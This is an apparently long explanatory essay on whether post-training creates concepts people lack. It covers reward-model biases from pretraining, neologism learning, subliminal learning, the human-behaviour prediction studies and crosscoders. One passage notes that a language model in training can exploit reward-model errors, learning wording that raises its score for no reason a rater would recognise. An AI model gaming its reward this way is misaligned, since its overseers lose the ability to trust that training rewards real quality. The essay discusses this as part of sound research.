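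This is only partly reassuring, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so reweighting can in principle make nearly anything common. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by about 72 billion relative to answers that get no reward. In practice, training can only reward answers the model writes, and it would almost never write one that started with a probability of one in a billion. But training happens in many small steps, and each step changes which answers the model is likely to write next. Developers can also weaken the penalty or remove it. Without the penalty, every mixture of passing answers is equally good, so the objective no longer favors the familiar method.

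### Why the formula doesn't settle what happens inside

The formula describes a model's outputs, and very different internal changes can produce the same outputs. In the three-answer example, the model could reach the ideal solution by adding 0, 1 and 3 to the final scores that it converts into probabilities for the three answers. The representations in earlier layers could all stay the same.

That shortcut works for one question. To do as well on new questions, the model has to work out which answers would earn a high reward. Rearranging the formula shows how much it has to know:

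$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

For a given question, the last term is the same for every answer. A model that reached the ideal solution for every question would therefore encode the reward of every answer, up to a constant for each question. If the reward depends only on politeness, the model can probably reuse a concept of politeness from pretraining, but if the reward depends on a distinction that no one has named, the model needs some way to track it. The equation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case describes a real model.

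A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that two models have similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes language models trained to predict the next token. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, then the internal states from which they compute the next token must be related by a linear transformation. That transformation can still stretch some directions more than others, which can change whether a penguin is nearer to a chicken or a whale.

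When the probabilities are only almost the same, the guarantee no longer holds. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that rank the same answer first for every input but arrange the answers differently in their internal representations. When a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, the arrangement of the others hardly affects its probabilities. By raising the top answer's probability in both models, the researchers could bring the KL divergence as close to zero as they liked while the internal arrangements stayed different. They also found that image classifiers trained separately on the same photographs could perform about equally well yet have quite dissimilar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example with a divergence of only 0.002 in which the models represent the inputs identically but the possible outputs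 differently.

Post-training starts from the base model's parameters, so there is no particular reason to expect it to rearrange all of the model's representations, which might differ that much between two separately trained networks. But the KL penalty doesn't prevent such a rearrangement, because it applies only to output probabilities.

### Where a reward model gets its preferences

The argument treats a reward as something outside the model that can pull it away from what it learned from human text. This is doubtful for RLHF, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reward model's judgment comes from that pretrained model.

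One study examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had put this question to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

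To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used psychologists' lists of words for agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("friends", "love"). Across 27 variations of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For 27 questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models really differ in what they favor. The differences were of medium size. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included between three and four communion words and two or three agency words.

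The researchers then looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns from the lists, and found the difference in both the instruction-following and the pretrained-only versions. They also used the formula for the ideal solution in reverse. If reward training multiplies old probabilities by an exponential of the reward, then any two models can be treated as "before" and "after", and the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities gives the reward that would have turned one into the other. They weighted this ratio by how likely the models were to use each word, so that very rare words didn't dominate the result. The implied reward for turning the small Gemma model into the small Llama one was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love", above only a formatting mark.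 "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models the researchers tried, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same settings and preference data for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. When they varied the amount of data, it took around 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. That many comparisons still didn't bring reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, into line with the other two. A pair of reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its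 preferences too.

This is good evidence that a reward model carries over a great deal from pretraining. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which human raters agreed with one another on only 68 and 72 percent of comparisons. When raters disagree, the data give the reward model little guidance, so the preferences it started with may determine which response it scores higher. RLHF therefore partly trains a model on the judgments of another model that learned from similar text, and those judgments are unlikely to produce concepts that no person has.

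But the study can't rule out such concepts. It measured preferences with lists of ordinary English words, so it could only find differences in the weight that models give to concepts people already have, such as love and freedom. The most obvious way for RLHF to create an unnamed concept would be through the reward model's errors. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models score some inputs wrongly, and that a language model in training can learn to exploit those inputs. The language model might learn to produce a pattern of wording that raises its score for no reason a rater would recognize. It would then have a use for a category that exists only because the reward model is imperfect.

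RLVR fits the argument better because an automatic check is not pretrained and inherits no preferences. Its result can depend on facts about numbers and programs that people may not have noticed. If reward training creates unnamed concepts, we are most likely to find them in models trained with RLVR on difficult problems.

### How to show that a concept has no name

The lack of a word for a concept is weak evidence that people lack the concept. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a coauthor of the paper on vocabulary, gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for a non-romantic affection that grows over time and is stronger than liking but weaker than love. English has no word for it, but a sentence can give English speakers a rough idea. Kim thinks they would need to learn much more about Korean culture to understand it fully.

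Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing words if the description were long enough. Whether a concept is "unnamed" is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask how much of the concept a short description captures. Researchers' failure to find a description also doesn't prove that none exists.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a method that could measure this. A neologism is a newly invented word. They used Gemma 3, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

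1. They chose a property of answers, such as being one sentence long, and had a stronger model write answers with that property to 700 varied questions, three times each.
2. They added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and appended a request containing it to every question, in the form "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the symbol.
3. They froze all of the model's parameters and trained only the list of numbers that stands for the new word. Training made the answers with the property more likely and the model's usual answers less likely.
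4. They asked the model what the new word meant, either by requesting synonyms or with a questionnaire of twelve open-ended questions. A stronger model condensed the answers to the questionnaire into one description.
5. They replaced the new word in the prompt with a synonym or with the description, and measured whether the answers still had the property. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The last step matters because a model can invent a plausible definition that has nothing to do with how it uses the word. The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples that a word or description closes:

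$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word or description} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

A score above 100 percent means that the answers had more of the property than the examples did.

| Property of the answers | Trained word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
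| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained words, even though nobody had trained the model to describe those words. The first synonym the model produced closed only 25 percent of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39 percent.

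A low score doesn't show that a concept has no name. In the row for "like", the trained word worked perfectly and the description closed only a third of the gap, which is the result one would expect from an unnamed concept. But the method had missed an easy description, which is that the answer uses the word "like" a lot.

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained it to associate with one-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". They thought this was a mistake until they tested it. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. When asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave little more than the names of three ingredients and an instruction to repeat. The word also shortened the answers of Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash,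 from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models consistently but seem to people to be unrelated to the original word. Another is "unrivaled", which makes answers more flattering.

These are odd names for ordinary concepts. People know what a short answer is, but the researchers were surprised that the model connected it with "lack". The connection may not be so alien, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing from it. Still, Hewitt reports that asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" captured something about the training examples that the obvious English description left out. Machine-only synonyms make a model's descriptions of itself harder to interpret, because a familiar word may affect the model in ways its dictionary meaning wouldn't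 suggest.

A smaller replication found that English instructions could match or outperform trained words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words for Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one for answers suited to children. The word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap, compared with 94.8 percent for the instruction that had produced its training examples. The word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for its instruction. When the researchers asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes used invented words such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. These inventions may not reflect a private vocabulary. Park and colleagues think they were probably garbled attempts at the new word,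 because the model had been allowed to produce that word without being trained to do so.

None of these experiments tests the argument about rewards. In nearly all of them, researchers taught the model a new word for a property they could already describe. In the original paper on vocabulary, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried to learn a concept from the model. They had an earlier Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them itself, then trained a new word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive recipe, and when asked for the opposite, it refused to give one. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference, and the English words "effusive" and "refusal" describe much of it.

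The later paper also trained a word for answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. This property is harder to learn from examples. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when asked with the trained word, but only 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The property is closer to a concept that people lack, because a person can state the definition but can't easily tell which answers meet it.

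A concept that people can't see in the data may still have a name. In an effect called subliminal learning, researchers tell a model to love cats and have it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too, although the numbers mean nothing to a reader. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the hidden preference with a method much like neologism learning. They froze a model and trained 128 vectors, in the place where a written instruction would normally go, to make the data as probable as possible. They then asked the model to put this artificial instruction into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data.

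In 18 of 20 attempts, covering four animals, the resulting text named the right animal. Several standard methods that search directly for a suitable instruction never produced text that did. When the researchers gave the recovered instructions to a model, it named the animal as its favorite 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the original instructions. Compared with having no instruction, the recovered text also improved predictions of the numbers about three quarters as much as the original did. These results show that the method works when a short description exists, as it did in every test because the researchers had written one. To find out what failure looks like, they would need to try the method on a concept that is known to resist description.

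Another approach tests a model's internal states directly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which consist of two models trained together. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Whatever the second model can't rebuild is information missing from the description. But a good reconstruction wouldn't prove that people could understand the description. The two models might learn shared, unusual meanings for ordinary words, as Gemma and Gemini seem to have done for "lack".

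To show that a reward created an unnamed concept, researchers would have to combine several of these tests. They could save a copy of a model before RLVR, find a distinction that the model uses only afterwards, and train a new word to stand for it. If the word worked but the best descriptions failed, they would still need to show that the same procedure finds good descriptions for equally complex familiar concepts. The property of using "like" a lot would have failed this check.

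## Two large studies that disagree about post-training

Base models already organize everyday objects much as people do, and we can't tell from the mathematics of reward training whether post-training changes that. Two large studies compared base models with post-trained ones and reached opposite conclusions. Studdiford and colleagues found that post-training was the best predictor, among the properties they examined, of a close match between how models and people organize objects. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do. Both results hold across several model families, so the conflict is unlikely to be due to chance.

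### Seventy-seven models and 128 objects

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 openly available models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They scored each model by how well its map accounted for the human THINGS map (R² after Procrustes alignment). Scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-J, a base model from 2021, to 0.49 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

Instruction-tuned models may differ from base models in other ways, such as size or age. To account for this, the researchers fitted a regression that included size, amount of training data, layer width and several other properties, and allowed for differences between model families. Instruction tuning had the largest coefficient, 0.13, meaning that instruction-tuned models had an R² about 0.13 higher than base models when the other properties were equal. The next strongest predictors, layer width and maximum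 input length, had coefficients of 0.04 to 0.05.

Comparing base models directly with their post-trained versions gives nearly the same figure. The full list of scores contains 18 such pairs. The post-trained version scored higher in 15 of them, and the average gain across all 18 was 0.14. The three exceptions were an early model and two very small ones, all of which scored below 0.2 before and after post-training.

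The result also held for 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "alienation". The coefficient for instruction tuning was larger for these words, at about 0.24, so the advantage isn't limited to visible things.

For a few models, developers had released a copy from each stage of post-training.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | none |
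| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Tülu 3 8B | not given | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The last row differs from the one Studdiford and colleagues printed, which seems to mix scores from two models. Their row, labeled Llama 3.1 8B, gives 0.358 for the base model and 0.424 after RLVR. But their full list gives 0.358 as the score of the finished Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, and 0.424 as the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta post-trained separately.

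With that correction, SFT raised the scores of all three models with a base score, and DPO raised the scores of all four models. RLVR added less than 0.01 to the scores of two models and removed about two thirds of the smaller OLMo's earlier gain. Three models are too few to show that RLVR moves models away from human concepts, but there is no sign in these results that it moves them closer.

Two further comparisons make the similarity scores harder to interpret. FastText, the older word-vector method, matched the human map notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that scored much lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The similarity scores therefore don't just measure how capable a model is. FastText also had an advantage unrelated to concepts, because researchers can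 compare its word vectors with the human map directly, whereas a language model has to understand the question and reply in the right format.

### Twenty-six million responses

For Psych-201, Binz and colleagues issued a public call for data and assembled transcripts from 208,021 participants, who gave 25,906,599 responses in hundreds of experiments. They then measured how well models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted those responses.

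They report the harm from post-training as an effect size called Cohen's $d$. For each experiment, it is the difference in average negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) divided by the standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{post-trained}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

Averaged over experiments, $d$ was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models extended to process images. All three are small by the usual conventions, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The best predictor overall was a base model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters.

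The method may be unfair to reasoning models. It measures the probability of the next response straight after the transcript, so these models could not write out their reasoning first.

The gap was wider in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so newer post-trained models may still predict people as well as older ones did, or better, even though they fall further short of their own base models.

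Post-training worsened results in every type of experiment, most of all in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they learned to predict human language. In reasoning tasks, people use shortcuts that lead to predictable mistakes. A base model may have learned to predict those mistakes, while post-training rewards correct answers. A model could stop predicting the mistakes without changing how it groups things.

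A simpler possibility is that post-training only makes models more confident. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning consistently does this without a matching gain in accuracy. It measured confidence by entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates probability on fewer answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the entropy of a Qwen model's answers fell from 0.43 to 0.13. A Llama model became more confident on school science questions, but its accuracy stayed at 82.2 percent.

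Overconfidence may explain part of post-trained models' worse NLL. But on the experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the answers these models gave the highest probability matched participants' answers less often, so post-training must also have changed which answers ranked highest.

### Centaur and what post-training imitates

These results do not show that all further training makes a model less like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, to produce a model called Centaur. They kept the original parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. They trained the new parameters only to make the participants' responses more probable.

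On participants whose data Centaur had not seen, the average NLL fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means the probability assigned to a typical human response rose from about 56 percent to 64 percent. That improvement corresponds to a $d$ of 0.20, which gives a rough idea of how small the losses of 0.07 to 0.14 are. Centaur also improved on logical reasoning, an unfamiliar kind of task, where the NLL fell from 1.92 to 1.65.

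When Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on the new experiments in Psych-201, it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, with an average benefit of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Centaur and an ordinary instruction-tuned model both learn by imitating examples, but Centaur's examples record what people did, including their mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model's examples show how a good assistant should reply.

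Smaller models benefit less reliably. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) gave the same kind of training to fourteen base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. All fourteen predicted new participants in the training experiments better than the study's best base model without this training. Only three beat that model on eighteen unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201. Much of what the smaller models learned evidently applied to particular experiments rather than to people in general.

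Oh and Gobet tested whether models like Centaur mostly continue patterns in a participant's earlier choices and ignore the task, as critics had argued. They replaced the specific items and outcomes in the transcripts with generic placeholders but kept the choices. This removed about 76 percent of what the models had gained from training and left their predictions worse than chance. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments, though they may also have been using the earlier choices.

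*Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the 2025 paper, also provides a little evidence about internal states. It used the model's activations to predict brain activity in five people reading short sentences. The average correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for the original Llama, and no single layer showed a significant difference. Training on people's choices evidently changed the model's predictions of behavior far more than it changed this measure of its representations.

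### Games in which the direction reverses

A third study found both results with a single method. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrank with each round. In another, a seller who might be lying tried to persuade a buyer that a product was good.

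For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the permitted next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They then correlated the model's probability of acceptance with what people had done. They excluded a pair of models from a game if either model assigned less than 80 percent of its probability to the permitted words, or if both models' predictions were very poor.

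The base model won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. It still won about five times as often as it lost whether both models received identical plain text or both received the post-trained model's chat template. The prompt format therefore doesn't explain the advantage.

Post-trained models usually predicted people's choices better in two other tests. The first used 2,416 games that people played only once, where each player picks one of two moves and the payoffs depend on both players' moves. The post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 model pairs. The second used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60 percent chance of $10 or an 80 percent chance of $7, and the post-trained model did better in 62 of 90 pairs.

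Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave. Someone playing a game once has no reason to retaliate or build a reputation, so textbook theory predicts their choices fairly well. In the single-round games, the Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) had a correlation of 0.62 with human choices, 0.41 with post-trained models' predictions, and 0.28 with base models' predictions. Over several rounds, people bluff and hold grudges, which a model that expects approved behavior fails to predict.

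The first round of the long games is a useful check because it has the same people and rules as later rounds but no history. Post-trained models won that round 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. Only the first-round lead in bargaining is clearly more than chance, but the change after the first round is large in all three games.

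### Objects and choices

The simplest explanation for the disagreement would be that the two large studies measured different things. Post-training might bring a model's object concepts closer to people's while making the model worse at predicting how people gamble, learn or bargain. Both studies would then be right, but only the object study would be about concepts.

The evidence doesn't divide that neatly, because many of the psycholinguistic experiments in Psych-201 concern meaning, including judgments of how similar two words are and the words people think of in response to another word. Psycholinguistics is one of the two areas where post-training did the most harm. But it also includes tasks that have little to do with concepts, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and Binz and colleagues averaged over all of them. The loss may therefore not extend to the word-similarity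 tasks, though nothing suggests that post-training helped with them.

Lotteries and single-round games involve choices, yet post-trained models predicted those better. The subject of an experiment is therefore a poor guide to which kind of model will better predict its results.

### Averages and individuals

The human map of objects is an average across people, so a model can match it without predicting any one person's responses. In Psych-201, a model has to predict every response from every participant, including unusual ones. Post-training might make a model better at giving typical answers and worse at predicting unusual ones.

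Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested something close to this. They combined 20 sets of survey and experimental data and asked models to predict how a whole group's answers would be distributed. If $P$ is the share of people who gave each answer, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ treats all answers as equally likely, the score is essentially

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|}{\sum_i |P_i - U_i|}\right)$$

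A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely.

Higher confidence can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how much people agree. Suppose 95 percent of people choose the first of two answers. A model that predicts 70 percent scores 44, and one that predicts 99 percent scores 91. If only 70 percent of people choose that answer, a model that predicts 60 percent scores 50, while one that predicts 95 percent scores −25.

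Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. The correlation between the amount of disagreement and the benefit of post-training was −0.94.

Hu and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate two effects of instruction tuning. Tuned models lost 1.74 points on average because their answers were less varied, but gained 6.46 points from everything else about the tuning, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following. However, they read base models' predictions from answer probabilities and asked tuned models to write theirs as percentages, so some of the gain may come from that difference in method.

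Still, the result suggests how both large studies could be right. Being better at following instructions helps a model on a test that asks a direct question. On Psych-201, the model only has to continue a transcript, so post-training would have the drawback of lower variety without this benefit.

Whether the human data are averages or individual responses probably matters less. Shapira and colleagues compared models with the share of people who made each choice in the lottery and single-round data, and with individual decisions in the long games. This difference fits their results except in the first round of bargaining, where the post-trained models won even though the data were individual decisions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also fits this explanation poorly. In its tests, leading general-purpose models, which are post-trained, did best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioral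 data did well at matching distributions.

### How base models handle the question

The base models in the study of objects may have scored low only because they were bad at answering direct questions. Some of their scores are hard to explain any other way. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.14, barely more than the 0.09 of a Gemma 3 model a hundredth its size, while Gemma 2 27B, from the previous generation, scored 0.37. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.10, while the older Qwen2 7B scored 0.29. The newer models are unlikely to know so much less about the objects than their predecessors. After instruction tuning, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored 0.46.

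Base models also failed in a similar way in the strategic games. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished line of structured data for the model to complete with a decision. When they used a looser ending instead, the total probability base models gave to the permitted words fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. They excluded cases where this probability was low. Studdiford and colleagues used a plain question, adding only "Answer:" for base models, so their scores may include many such cases.

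Correlations with benchmarks support the same conclusion. Among models with published benchmark scores, similarity to people correlated at 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a test of reasoning, and at 0.68 with IFEval, a test of instruction following. The two benchmarks correlated at only 0.44 with each other, so together they would account for about 70 percent of the variation in the models' similarity to people. This doesn't prove that instruction following caused the greater similarity, since the models that follow instructions well are mostly post-trained and could also differ in their concepts.

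The best evidence that base models have the concepts comes from tests that don't ask them questions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues predicted people's THINGS choices better from a base model's internal states than from FastText. FastText compared so well with base models only when the models had to answer questions.

Difficulty answering the questions can't explain every gain. Models can already answer simple questions after SFT, yet DPO still raised the scores of all four models in the table above, by 0.04 on average. DPO may have changed their concepts slightly. It may also have made their answers more consistent, which would improve their maps even if the concepts stayed the same.

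### How confidence affects the two scores

Studdiford and colleagues sampled each model's answers at random from its probabilities, using the model's default settings. The 128 objects allow about a million different questions like "is this object more like that one or the other?", so 35,000 answers cover only 3 or 4 percent of them, and the model usually gets each question only once. If its most likely answer has a probability of 60 percent, the sampled answer will be the other one 40 percent of the time, and the map has to be fitted to those answers too.

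Suppose that 70 percent of people think a penguin is more like a chicken than like a whale, and that post-training raises a model's probability of saying "chicken" from 60 to 95 percent. One of the two studies would score the model as more similar to people after this change, and the other would score it as less similar.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "chicken" | 60% | 95% |
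| How often its answer matches the majority | 60% | 95% |
| NLL on people's individual answers (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The post-trained model would look more like people in the first study because it gives cleaner data for a map. In the second study, it would look less like people because it answers "whale" too rarely to match the 30 percent of people who do. Yet both models rate the penguin as more like a chicken than a whale, and their concepts need not differ in this example.

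A model's answers can also understate what it has learned about the variety among people. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models each open-ended survey question 200 times. When Qwen2.5 7B was asked for an occupation in a fixed wording, its answers were about as varied as a random choice between two equally likely jobs. With ten different wordings, they were about as varied as a choice among nearly seven. Any single wording therefore failed to show the full range of answers the model could give.

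Post-trained models' extra confidence can explain some of the disagreement between the two studies without any change in the models' concepts. It can't explain all of it, because in Psych-201 these models' top answers also matched people's less often, which extra confidence wouldn't cause.

### Earlier responses in the prompt

The studies also differ in whether the prompts include a history, which may matter more than whether the data are averages. In the study of objects, every question stood alone. A Psych-201 transcript contains everything the participant did up to that point, and the prompts in the long games contain the earlier rounds. Base models did better in the tests that included a history, while post-trained models did better in the others, including single-round games, lotteries and the first round of bargaining.

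Shapira and colleagues attribute this to people departing further from textbook behavior once they have a history with an opponent. But the models could equally be the cause. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a document in the way it has gone so far. If a participant has rejected three low offers, a base model may predict a fourth rejection, while a post-trained model may still predict what a reasonable person would do.

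This would also fit another finding by Binz and colleagues. Giving models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. A participant's earlier responses may already contain most of the information the model can use.

Researchers could fairly easily tell the two versions apart by scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 transcript, or by removing the earlier responses and checking whether the base models lose their advantage.

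### An experiment that could settle it

The evidence best supports a combination of causes for the disagreement. Base models did badly on the prompted questions, post-training made answers more consistent, and Psych-201 scored models lower for the resulting loss of variety while giving base models a history to work from. All of this could happen without post-training changing how models group objects. But Psych-201 also shows that post-training changed which responses models predict people will give, and the studies can't rule out that a change in the models' concepts caused this.

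A direct test may not need new human data. Researchers could write out the odd-one-out choices behind the human map of objects as transcripts like those in Psych-201, and then put the two studies' questions to the same models about the same objects:

1. Take many pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, including copies from each stage of post-training.
2. Present each triplet in three formats: as a direct question, after several answered examples from other people, and at the end of one participant's transcript.
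3. Record the probability of each possible answer instead of letting the model choose one at random.
4. Score the probabilities against both the individual's answer and the majority's.
5. Adjust each model's confidence to the level that best fits a separate set of human answers, then score it again.

For the last step, if a model gives answer $i$ the probability $p_i$, the adjusted probability is

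$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where a $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. Its favorite answer stays the same, so any difference that remains after the adjustment can't be a matter of overall confidence.

Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Post-training improves object concepts | The post-trained model wins in all three formats |
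| Base models mishandle direct questions | Its lead disappears once the prompt contains answered examples |
| Post-trained models are overconfident | Adjusting confidence removes the base model's advantage on individual answers |
| Averages differ from individuals | The winner depends on whose answer counts, whatever the format |
| Base models make better use of history | The base model wins only with the participant's own transcript |

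Several of these could be true at once, which is why the experiment has to vary the format, the target and the confidence separately.

Even a clear result would only describe the models' answers. To find out whether post-training changes the representations, researchers would also need to build a map of the same objects from each model's activations, before and after post-training, and compare both maps with the human one. If post-training improved the answers but left the activation map unchanged, the model would have become better at expressing concepts it already had.

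## Comparing the features of a base model and its chat version

Several research teams have compared the internal states of base models with those of the chat versions trained from them. They looked for individual features, or for directions that stand for one idea such as truth or sadness, and didn't use the human map of objects. Their results are better evidence of which concepts each version contains than of how it arranges them.

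### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once with a single list of features. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run both models on the same text $x$ and record their activations at one layer, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$.
2. An encoder turns both sets of numbers into one list of feature activations $f_j(x)$, most of which are zero.
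3. Every feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model. They give the direction and strength with which the feature contributes to that model's activations.
4. The crosscoder multiplies each feature's activation by its decoder vectors and adds up the results to reconstruct both models' activations:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

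5. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder vectors and the constants $b$ to make both reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

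A value of 1 means that only the chat model uses the feature, 0 means that only the base model uses it, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. By convention, features with values above 0.9 count as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared.

A crosscoder is poorly suited to detecting changes in how concepts are arranged. For example, post-training might weaken the "bird" feature for penguins but not for robins, moving the penguin closer to the whale. The crosscoder has only one activation for "bird" on each text, and the ratio between the feature's two decoder vectors is the same for every bird. The change would have to appear in another feature or in the reconstruction error, and "bird" would still count as shared.

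### Why most chat-only features were artifacts

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web pages and chat logs. The usual way to keep few features active is to penalize each feature by its activation times the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. This method identified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were artifacts of the penalty, which can make a shared concept look chat-only.

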